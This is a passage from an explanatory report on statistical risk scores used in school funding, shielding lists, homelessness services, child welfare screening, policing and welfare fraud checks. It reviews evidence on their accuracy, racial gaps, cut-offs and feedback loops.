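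Total at-risk money nearly tripled in the first year, and 14 of the 17 county districts got at least as much as before, contrary to the impression some of the coverage gave. The payment per pupil had risen thirteenfold, so a school received the same amount as before if about one in 13 of its lunch-eligible pupils were funded under the new test. Mater Academy of Nevada, a group of charter schools in Las Vegas with many poor pupils, went from 1,951 funded pupils to 45, or one in 43, and its at-risk money fell from about $470,000 to $141,000. Somerset Academy of Las Vegas went from 2,358 to 302, or one in eight, and its money rose from about $568,000 to $948,000. Yet the principal of one Somerset campus, which had more than 250 low-income children and about a dozen who were homeless, told the New York Times that the score had not identified a single pupil there.

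Lunch eligibility is a poor measure of hardship in Nevada, so it was reasonable to look for another. Federal rules let a school offer free meals to everyone if enough of its pupils qualify, and the government had lowered the required share from 40% to 25%. By early 2024, Nevada expected 380,000 pupils, or more than 78%, to be eligible the following year. The old at-risk category, which was based on lunch eligibility, could therefore grow without any family becoming poorer.

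*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state, found that the new test flagged 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils, 9% of white pupils and 4% of Asian pupils in 2023–24, and 54% of children in foster care. The model still used race and gender that year, but Infinite Campus removed both, along with country of birth, before the 2024–25 school year. A higher rate of flags for Black families means more investigations in Allegheny County, but in Nevada it means more money for their children's schools, so removing race from the model was not clearly in Black pupils' interest.

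### Leaving the category without changing

Tanner and colleagues found that 29,408 (47%) of the 63,047 pupils in the first funded group were no longer in it a year later. About 10,400 had graduated or left Nevada's public schools, and 2,000 had moved to another funding category. The other 17,000 no longer had a score in the lowest fifth. About 27,000 pupils joined the group, so its size hardly changed.

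Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns for more school funding, argues in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that the 17,000 lost help because the help was working. Some probably did improve, but a relative threshold can also drop a pupil because other pupils' scores got worse. Infinite Campus also retrains its model about once a year, which can change a pupil's score even if their record stays the same. The study doesn't separate these causes. The figures also don't show how many of the 17,000 had received extra help, because the money goes to districts and not to individual children.

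The swings in funding are a problem for anyone hiring staff. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that Washoe County, which includes Reno, had its at-risk funding cut by a third, from $15 million to $10 million. That is correct for the second year, though $10 million was still more than twice what the county got under the lunch rule. Payments can also be out of date because they follow the previous year's count. One charter school leader told the state's school funding commission that all three pupils for whom the school received at-risk money had already graduated.

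Between 2024–25 and 2025–26, the number of pupils funded as at risk fell by 16% because more pupils in the lowest fifth of scores were getting a different payment. The number in the lowest fifth rose slightly, as the table shows. If Nevada counted pupils under every heading that applied to them, 95,477 would be funded as at risk. Brown and Tonking calculate that the payment for each would then fall from $3,301 to $1,762 if total at-risk funding stayed the same.

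Nevada has been slow to revise its cut-off. In March 2024 the commission voted to remove the fixed one-fifth cut-off from the law and let the State Board set the number every two years. In May 2026 this was still only a possible topic for a bill, according to Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026). The State Board has been reviewing other measures, including chronic absence from school, but a 2025 law barred any replacement from taking effect before the 2026–27 school year (Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025)). A working group of the commission was waiting for data on what the at-risk money had achieved, which the state would need to choose between many small payments and a few large ones.

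### When a gap in the file raises the score

In February 2021 the British government announced that it would add about 1.7 million people in England to the shielding list, its register of people at the highest risk from covid-19. It added them because of a new method of assessing risk, not a change in their health. Doctors and officials had built the list mainly from named medical conditions, but the National Health Service (NHS) had now run patients' records through QCovid, a model developed by a team led from the University of Oxford. The model used age, sex, ethnicity, weight, deprivation and medical conditions to estimate a person's risk of catching covid-19 and dying of it.

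There was a good case for doing this. When the developers tested the model on past records, the fifth of adults with the highest predicted risk accounted for 94% of covid deaths. A list of diagnoses would miss someone whose moderate risks from age, weight and kidney disease added up to a high overall risk. People on the list were advised to stay at home, but about 820,000 of those added were aged 19 to 69 and also moved up the queue for a vaccine.

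But a model of this kind needs a value for every variable, and many medical records had no ethnicity or no recent weight. The NHS filled these gaps with default values that leaned towards higher risk. Suppose the threshold is a 0.5% risk of death and a man's true risk is 0.3%. If the default for ethnicity multiplies his risk by 1.4 and the default for weight multiplies it by 1.3, his estimate becomes 0.3% × 1.4 × 1.3 ≈ 0.55%, and he gets a letter saying he is extremely vulnerable. Healthy people who seldom see a doctor are among the most likely to have such gaps. Outdated records also caused errors. Some women were on the list because they had once had diabetes during a pregnancy, even though the diabetes had since gone away.

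The 1.7 million were people the model placed above the cut-off, some of them because information was missing from their records. The default was still defensible in the emergency of early 2021, because an unnecessary letter caused worry and perhaps weeks indoors, while a missing one could leave somebody unvaccinated who was likely to die if infected. Doctors could take patients off the list, and the government ended the advice to shield in England at the start of April.

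A missing record can raise or lower a score, depending on how the system's builders handle it. QCovid's defaults raised the estimate, whereas a missing treatment record lowered it in the county with empty files. Allegheny County returns no score for such families, which is more honest but leaves the screener without help. Any of these approaches can be right, but the choice changes who counts as at risk, and the people affected seldom learn that a choice was made.

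Nevada's score has a similar weakness. Kratsch told Education Week that the model is more likely to perform poorly for an 11th grader who has just arrived from a state that doesn't use the company's software. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* reports that some principals didn't know what the 75 factors were, so their schools may not have been recording all of them. A school could then lose money because of its record-keeping.

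### A vulnerability index for homeless people

Agencies that house homeless people can avoid gaps in their records by asking people directly. For years, many American cities did this with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). A worker or volunteer asked about topics such as health, drug use, sexual assault and contact with emergency services, and the answers were added up to give a score.

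American Scientist's *High-Tech Homelessness* (2018), an extract from Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, describes how Los Angeles used scores to allocate housing help to homeless people. People scoring 0 to 3 were judged to need no housing. Those scoring 4 to 7 could be assessed for a temporary rent subsidy, and those scoring 8 or more for permanent housing with support. In practice capacity set the cut-off, because Los Angeles had far fewer homes than people above these thresholds. When a home became free, a second program looked for the eligible person with the greatest need, so someone who scored 10 could still get nothing. Of the 31,124 people surveyed since 2014, the system had connected 9,627 with housing or "housing-related resources", which could mean a flat or a few hundred dollars towards a deposit.

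The score also depended on what people were willing to tell a stranger. A man who denied his drug use would score lower than one who admitted the same habit, but he had reason to be careful. The full privacy notice, shown only on request, listed 168 organisations that could receive people's answers, including the Los Angeles police in some circumstances.

In 2018, researchers led by the psychologist Molly Brown reported that the questionnaire had poor reliability in one Midwestern county. People who took it more than once often got different scores, and the scores did not predict well who would return to homeless services. Some of the differences may have reflected real changes, since a person's situation on the street can shift within weeks. But with cut-offs at 4 and 8, a one-point difference between two interviewers' scores could change what a person was eligible for.

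In 2019 C4 Innovations, a consultancy, analysed assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State and found that people of colour tended to score lower than white people, so they were placed further back in the queue for permanent housing. An average difference can't prove bias, because the groups might differ in need, but bias would be consistent with what is known about the questions. Several concern illnesses or services, and people may answer no because they lack access to services or don't have enough trust to mention an illness. The cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied understated Black patients' illness in much the same way.

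OrgCode, the consultancy that developed the VI-SPDAT with the non-profit Community Solutions, announced at the end of 2020 that it would phase the tool out. No single tool has replaced it. Los Angeles worked with local universities on a revised questionnaire. Allegheny County had already switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a model that uses county records instead of interviews. It predicts how likely a person is to be admitted to a psychiatric hospital, booked into jail or seen repeatedly in emergency rooms if they stay homeless.

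With the model, people don't have to describe a sexual assault to a volunteer, and two workers who enter the same person will get the same score. But it has the same problems as labels and files. A jail booking depends partly on where the police patrol, and people who have just arrived in Pittsburgh or who avoid hospitals have few records. The model may miss people the county has no record of, just as the questionnaire missed people who wouldn't talk.

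### A crude rule that people can check

Most other states use family poverty to decide which pupils are at risk. Educate Nevada Now wants Nevada to do the same through direct certification, which automatically qualifies children for free lunches because their families already receive certain public benefits. A parent can check whether this applies and correct a mistake with a letter from the benefits office. A school can estimate next year's count, and changing the rule takes a public decision. Direct certification would also be steadier, as it would have dropped 28% of its pupils between the two years that Tanner and colleagues compared, against 47% under the score.

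By contrast, Infinite Campus has published the factors in its score but keeps their weights secret. Parents and head teachers therefore cannot work out why one child scores 71 and another 74, although the difference is worth more than $3,000 to the school. The secrecy also makes the score less useful for its original purpose of helping staff decide what a struggling pupil needs.

Supporters of the finer score argue that the crude rule spends money on many children who are doing well. The Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) heard that direct certification covers about 140,000 pupils, of whom only 36% are in the lowest fifth of scores. Guy Hobbs, who chairs the commission, argues that spreading a fixed sum over a larger group leaves less for each pupil. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent at the education department, said that $200 buys a pupil nothing.

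This argument depends on the score correctly identifying pupils in danger of not graduating. Infinite Campus has shown Nevada figures suggesting that its predictions are about 95% accurate, but predicting that every pupil will graduate on time would be about 80% accurate. Tanner and colleagues say they assume the score works. They found that 60% of flagged pupils were at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of the rest. This is reassuring, but the gap is partly a result of the model already using academic performance. A better test would be to compare how well the score and direct certification predicted which past pupils graduated, and Nevada has the records to do this.

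A score's rules can be public. That doesn't make the score good, but it lets outsiders find the faults. Anyone can work out the Danish child protection score by hand from its ten numbers, which is how Hansen and colleagues showed that it favoured teenagers over babies. The VI-SPDAT was a simple sum that a homeless person could have added up, and outsiders were able to find that it was unreliable. Direct certification has predictable faults, such as missing a poor family that never applied for benefits, and a school can look for those children.

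Some of the harm comes from the cut-off itself, whether it is applied to a crude rule or a fine-grained score. David Knight, who studies education finance at the University of Washington, told Education Week that Nevada should have reduced the payment gradually as scores rise, so that a child scoring 73 would bring in slightly less money than a child scoring 72, instead of none. That would reduce the yearly swings in funding, but the weights used in the score would still be secret.

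Nevada could also fund every directly certified pupil and use the score only to add pupils who are not directly certified. About a quarter of the flagged pupils are in that group, so this would cover roughly 155,000 children. On the 2025–26 budget, schools would get about $1,100 for each child, a third of the present payment but more than four times what they got under the lunch rule.

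## Do risk scores change decisions, and for the better?

In Nevada, a pupil's score, if low enough, can bring a school money regardless of what its teachers think of the pupil. In most child welfare agencies, a staff member still makes the decision, so a score can protect or harm a child only if it changes what that person does. Several research teams have measured whether scores change staff decisions, mostly using tools built by the developers of Allegheny County's tool.

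### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Allegheny County gave its tool to all its screeners at once in August 2016, so nobody can compare staff who had it with staff who didn't. Researchers have to compare decisions from before and after that date, when other things were changing too. One way to do this is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another group that the same events should have affected equally. For the racial gap in investigations, the calculation is

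(Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, report how often staff investigated children named in discretionary reports. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 52.5% of Black children and 41.2% of white children, a gap of 11.3 percentage points. Afterwards they investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9.0 points. The 2.3-point narrowing is the tool's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

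Rittenhouse and colleagues applied the method to 79,725 discretionary calls from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call that named a Black child than one that named only white children. Afterward, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among calls with the same score and similar allegations, it narrowed by 3.1 points, from 6.4. The gap showed no steady trend before 2016, which supports crediting the tool. It fell sharply when the tool was introduced but then widened again. The reduction lasted among calls with scores of 18 to 20, most of which come under the high-risk protocol.

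The two studies differ on how the racial gap narrowed. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, staff investigated more Black and white children, and the increase was larger for white children. In the study with the longer data, the investigation rate fell by about four percentage points for calls naming a Black child and by less than one point for other calls. The studies cover different years, and the first counts children while the second counts calls.

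Rittenhouse and colleagues had a better comparison for removals. The county has to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the score cannot affect which of those families it visits. If a new policy or a change among judges had narrowed the racial gap in removals generally, the gap should have narrowed after abuse reports too. But the gap in removals within three months narrowed by only 0.1 points for abuse reports, compared with 1.8 points for discretionary calls. The difference, 1.7 points, is the estimated effect of the tool, which is 48% of the earlier gap.

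This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations, with a 95% interval from a narrowing of 3.5 points to a widening of 0.1 points. The data also contain no abuse reports from before 2015, so the comparison period before the tool was introduced is only 19 months.

The paper discloses that two of its three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it. Their involvement is a reason to look closely at the definitions the researchers had to choose, especially their definition of a mistake, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

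### What counts as a mistake

Rittenhouse and colleagues count a closed call as a false negative if a court removes a child named in it within six months. They count an investigation as a false positive if no removal follows in that time or, in a second version, if the investigator confirms no allegation. These are shares of all discretionary calls:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
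|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call closed, child later removed | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Call investigated, no child removed | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Call investigated, no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every kind of error became less common for both white and Black families. False negatives fell by about 0.3 percentage points in each group, a 22% reduction for white families and an 11% reduction for Black families, whose rate had been twice as high.

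These measures repeat the model's label over a shorter period. If a child suffers at home for a year and nobody calls again, closing the case counts as correct. If an investigator helps a family so well that nobody needs to remove the child, the investigation counts as a false positive. The researchers acknowledge this second problem, which matters most for scores of 18 to 20. In that group, the high-risk protocol made needless investigations more common if "needless" means that no child was removed, but less common if it means that no allegation was confirmed.

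### Following the score alone

Cheng and colleagues also considered a hypothetical policy of letting the score decide, with the county investigating every call that scored 15 or more. This would have produced roughly as many investigations as staff decisions did.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
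| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 points |

A cut-off of 15 produces one of the widest gaps, but the score alone did worse than staff at every cut-off from 10 upwards.

Rittenhouse and colleagues appear to show the tool narrowing the racial gap, while Cheng and colleagues appear to show staff narrowing a gap that the tool would have widened. Both can be true because the first study compares staff who have the tool with staff who don't, and the second compares staff who have the tool with the tool on its own. A county needs the first comparison before it adopts the tool and the second before it cuts its screeners.

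The high-risk protocol helps explain how a score with a wide racial gap can reduce the gap in decisions. Before the tool, staff were 9.2 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family when both would have scored 18 to 20. The protocol made investigation the default for everyone in that group, and the difference shrank by 6.0 points. But Black families get high scores more often, so if staff had followed the score in every case, the gap in decisions would have been the 20 points in the last row.

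Staff overruled the score in both directions. They closed the calls of 22.3% of Black children and 17.6% of white children whom the score alone would have sent to an investigator. They investigated 13.1% of Black children and about 19.5% of white children whose calls the score alone would have closed. (The paper also prints 29.5% for that last figure, which doesn't fit its own totals.)

In 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Most were looking for immediate danger, not trying to close a racial gap, and they distrusted the score when it seemed to reflect a family's history with public agencies. One screener wanted to close a call with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody. Another wanted to investigate a call with a score of 11, in which a mother of four was said to be using drugs and some of the children had serious dental problems.

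Measured by new reports and removals, the score would have been right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for staff using the tool. But the screeners rejected this measure. They said that divorced parents report each other out of spite and that teenagers sometimes enter foster care after a quarrel at home. One pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement raises the chance of removal.

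Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can credit the tool with the fall from 11.3 to 9.0 points, because state law and county practice were changing in the same period. The comparison with abuse reports partly addresses this objection for removals, but not for investigations, because the county investigates every abuse report with or without the tool.

### When the screen showed the wrong number

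For the first 17 months, some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong because a faulty database query returned zeros for some variables, such as a family's past contact with child welfare. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and used the error as a natural experiment.

After the tool arrived, staff still investigated about 45% of calls, but they picked more of the high-scoring ones. Among calls whose correct score met the high-risk rule, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

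But staff did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were as likely to investigate a high-risk family when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

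Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of the mistaken calls were probably near the cut-off anyway, so the error may not have caused all of those investigations.

The study is good evidence that screeners read the files, but weaker evidence that they recognised danger, because the correct score summarises the same records they could open themselves. The test could not distinguish a correct score from one that was wrong because the records were biased. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join later will have the same skill. Experience seems to matter. At another hotline, or possibly the same one, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that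 senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to investigate calls with the same score.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

The strongest evidence that a score can help children comes from a large Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a randomised trial of 4,681 children that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. A computer randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see, and a household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. Like Allegheny's score, this one predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, but it did not trigger a default decision.

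Grimon and Mills then obtained statewide hospital records, which child welfare staff do not write. They counted six kinds of visit that can signal maltreatment, including injuries, urgent admissions and contact with drugs or alcohol, and combined them into an index of harm.

| | Without the score | Effect of access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
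| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Substance-related visits per 100 children | 7.9 | −3.4 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment code per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 (16%) | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-value for the index is just under that threshold, but the one for the injury result, which people quote most, is above it. Maltreatment codes are too rare to support a conclusion. The differences for all six kinds of visit were in the direction of benefit.

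Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. With a simple count of visits, the reduction is 13% (p = 0.100). They also had not planned the test on the worst 1%. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 60% figure amounts to about 20 children.

Still, a randomised trial with outcomes from outside the agency is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Grimon and Mills also found a pattern that is hard to explain by chance alone. A fault kept the score off the screen for 11% of the children in the treatment group, and those children did no better than the control group.

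Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6% when it had not. When teams with the score closed a call, the child also had fewer harm-related hospital visits later, though that difference is significant only at the 10% level. Surprisingly, teams with the score investigated no more families than teams without it, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families for other reasons.

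Teams that saw the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about four points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's past, so the team could think about what had changed.

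This trial's findings about race are uncertain. Earlier drafts reported that the tool had highly significantly reduced disparities in harm, but that result came from a software error, which the current version corrects. The estimates still point to smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the finding that teams stopped investigating low-scoring Black children at unusually high rates is based on groups as small as 23.

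### What caseworkers said about the numbers

In another Colorado trial, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed meetings in Douglas County soon after it introduced a similar tool. The transcripts cover 207 reports and include what people said when a score came up. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and could see a score for some of them.

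When the score matched their own judgment, teams said so and moved on. Extreme scores got attention, but people didn't know what to make of scores in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another thought such scores were useless. The screen also showed how often courts had removed children with each score, which would have shown what a 12 meant, but the teams discussed only the number itself.

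When the score differed from their own judgment, teams discounted it, saying that it relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to a parent's drinking, or left out the latest events. Some of these explanations were sound because the model did not use the current report, but others were guesses. For example, caseworkers attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which this model did not use.

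Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision, both towards more intervention. After a score of 16, one team looked again at a child's cuts, and after a score of 20, another alerted colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across the 207 reports, scores had no significant association with decisions, but a sample of that size could easily miss a modest one.

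The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast with the larger trial. Douglas County's teams looked at the score after they had discussed the case and formed a view, so it could only confirm or contradict that view. Teams in the other county looked it up after hearing the allegation, before they deliberated. This explanation is a guess, because the meetings differed in other ways and no study has randomised the order, though it would be easy to test.

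### Results from other counties

Effects elsewhere are mostly small. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western county whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose the gentler of two kinds of inquiry. There was no change for high-risk families, and the effects faded over time.

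Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk models reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. Agencies decide whether to confirm maltreatment, so the fall could mean less maltreatment, fewer mistaken findings or more missed cases.

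*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Showing supervisors the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

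Here the staff did act on high scores. The lower number of later reports is encouraging, though people also have less reason to report parents whose child has been removed. If the model predicts removal, the extra placements could also start a feedback loop.

### A useful score and a valid category

None of these trials directly tests whether the families classed as high-risk are the ones whose children are in most danger. A score that measures danger poorly can still help, for example by prompting a tired team to ask about a younger brother, and an accurate score can change nothing if the people who see it trust their own judgement more.

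A narrower racial gap doesn't validate the category either. A county that chose families by lottery would have almost no gap but would miss most of the children who needed help. To know whether the narrowing in Allegheny County was an improvement, we need to know how much danger the children were in. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to estimate this by comparing children with the same potential for maltreatment, a method that researchers also used in Michigan. The gap in investigations fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points. They defined maltreatment as a removal within six months, which the tool does not directly influence, and got similar results when they used later investigations instead. But both outcomes depend on what agencies and courts decided, so neither is an independent measure of danger.

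The Colorado trial does include one good test of how well the scores rank children by risk. Scores for children in the control group were calculated but never displayed, so they could not influence how anyone handled those cases. Children in that group with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that can signal maltreatment. This agrees with the earlier comparison of scores and injuries in Pittsburgh, and it suggests that the scores probably do more than predict the agency's own habits. Poverty could still explain part of the pattern in both places.

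Evidence that children with higher scores suffer more harm on average doesn't justify a particular cut-off. Grimon and Mills estimated the effect of forcing the county's teams to investigate high-scoring children, and concluded that teams free to use their judgement probably did better. They suggest that high-scoring children often come from families the agency already knows well, so another investigation might add little. About 30% of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year.

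Researchers can test the effect of the cut-off by comparing households just below and just above it. In Allegheny County, households with top scores of 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but only the second group comes under the high-risk protocol. If the two groups' children later differ in injuries, the protocol is the most likely reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention work in progress on the effects of investigations at that threshold.

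## How can being classified leave people more exposed to harm?

The trials of risk scores compared staff who saw a score with staff who did not. Few studies compare people classified as at risk with similar people who were not, so many claims that classification harms people are based on interviews, simulations or argument.

### From "at risk" to "a risk"

In March 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom a model had ranked among the most likely to be murdered. The model used only records of who had been arrested together. For each person, it counted how many of their fellow arrestees, and how many people arrested with those fellow arrestees, had later been murdered. Police headquarters sent the names to district commanders as "persons of interest" and let each commander decide what to do. Some had officers visit the people on the list, some told officers to make contact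 if they came across them, and some did both.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared the people on the list with a similar group drawn from 17,754 others who also had links to murder victims. Over the next year, the people on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered than the comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list of likely victims to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

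This is unusually good evidence that a classification can expose people to something they would otherwise have avoided, although it doesn't come from a randomised trial. The two groups had similar ages and arrest records, but those on the list had higher average risk scores (269 against 209), which the researchers had to adjust for statistically. Some of the people arrested may also have been guilty, in which case the list helped to solve crimes.

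From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam's welfare office used a model to rank the city's roughly 30,000 benefit recipients by how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The investigations ranged from checks on bank statements to home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

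Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, obtained and tested the model. The city handed over the code and the model file but withheld the training data on privacy grounds. It sent charts of the data instead, and the reporters found that the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names.

The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, languages spoken, length of relationships and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined the results of 500 decision trees, each applying up to nine tests to a person's data, into a score between 0 and 1. The label came from past investigations and covered both accidental and deliberate breaches.

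Lighthouse Reports checked how often different groups scored in the top 10%. A simple comparison of women and men can mislead, because the women in the data may also be younger or have more children. The reporters therefore made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a woman and everyone in the other to a man, and scored both. Writing d = 1 for a high-risk score, G for the group and C for everything else about a person, this tests whether

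P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

They did the same for other variables and for combinations of them:

| Group | Compared with | How many times as likely to score in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men, otherwise identical | 1.25 |
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch, otherwise identical | 2.2 |
| People who had struggled with money | People who had not (simple comparison) | More than 2 |
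| Mothers with money problems | Men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 |

Money trouble, a reason to need welfare, also raised a person's score for suspected cheating. Being young raised the score too, and age was by far the most important variable. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

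The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases. If the 50% improvement is relative to that rate, about 32 of every 100 people the model picked had broken a rule, often by accident, and the other 68 went through an investigation that found nothing.

The city did not release the outcomes, so the reporters could not test whether the model was less accurate for some groups than for others. People with money problems may break the reporting rules more often, perhaps because their income is irregular, or investigators may have checked them more in the past. The tests are strong evidence about what raised the score, but they don't measure how flagged people fared compared with similar people the office left alone. The investigation was itself a burden, however.

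Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias but defended the purpose of the checks. It said that people must report changes in their lives, and that "the longer this takes, the more unpleasant the outcome" for them. That is a fair point, since someone overpaid for two months owes much less than someone overpaid for two years. But it justifies checking people early, which random checks can also do.

The city had already paused the model in 2021, after auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city later stopped work on a replacement because it could not rule out bias, according to Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*. The English translation of this official entry also states that the model did not use age, which contradicts the reporters' tests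 and the city's own evaluation.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tried to build a fairer model, with 15 variables and none for gender or ethnic background. In a test that had no consequences for applicants, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city then reweighted the training cases, and most of the gap disappeared. But the correction moved the burden of mistaken suspicion onto other people without making it smaller. In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The pilot also led to more investigations, while the share that found a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model that November.

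### Scrutiny that creates records

Being flagged can also raise a person's next score, because the extra scrutiny adds to the records that the model uses.

Suppose an agency can make 200 visits a year across two equally risky districts, where one visit in ten finds a problem. By chance, it starts with 55 problems on file in district A and 45 in district B. It classes the district with more records as high risk and makes 150 of its visits there.

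| | Visits to A | Visits to B | New records in A | New records in B | Total on file, A | Total on file, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 55 | 45 |
| Year 1 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 70 | 50 |
| Year 2 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 85 | 55 |
| Year 3 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 60 |

At the start, district A had 22% more records than district B. After three years it has 67% more, though nobody in either district has changed their behaviour. An analyst who only counted the records would conclude that the agency had chosen the right district. Dividing them by the number of visits would correct this mistake, because both districts have one record for every ten visits.

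Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that the outcome can be more extreme. In their model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day, with odds proportional to the number of crimes recorded in each so far. The officer then adds any crime found there to the records. If patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

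Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people report crimes whether or not an officer is there. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run share of patrols, x, that goes to the area with less crime:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ )

Here λ is that area's true share of crime, which is 10/21 or 47.6% in the example. κ is the weight of residents' reports from both areas divided by the weighted difference between what patrols find in each. Putting the 10% and 11% rates into the formula gives:

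| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 10% area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |

The runaway result depends on the system learning almost entirely from its own patrols. The formula assumes that residents of both areas report crimes equally well, which may not be true. Ensign and colleagues show how to adjust the records before they enter the system so that it learns the true rates.

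Child protection agencies rely mostly on calls from outsiders, so the feedback loop should be weaker there than in policing. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017) measured part of it in data on 825,763 American children. The paper reasoned that if contact with services generates extra reports, those reports must come from the staff who provide the services. Among children reported a second time, mental health or social service staff were the only reporters in 9.0% of cases where the family had received services after the first report, and in 7.4% where it had not.

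From this difference, Drake and colleagues estimate that extra scrutiny raised the number of re-reports for the served families by about 4.5% after three months and 1.8% after three years. They conclude that the effect is real but very small. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* supports this conclusion. Among children first reported for neglect whose reporters were recorded, 94% of those reported again had been reported by a different source, for example first by a doctor and later by a teacher. People in one service can't see reports made by another, so the later reporters are unlikely to be reacting to a family's file.

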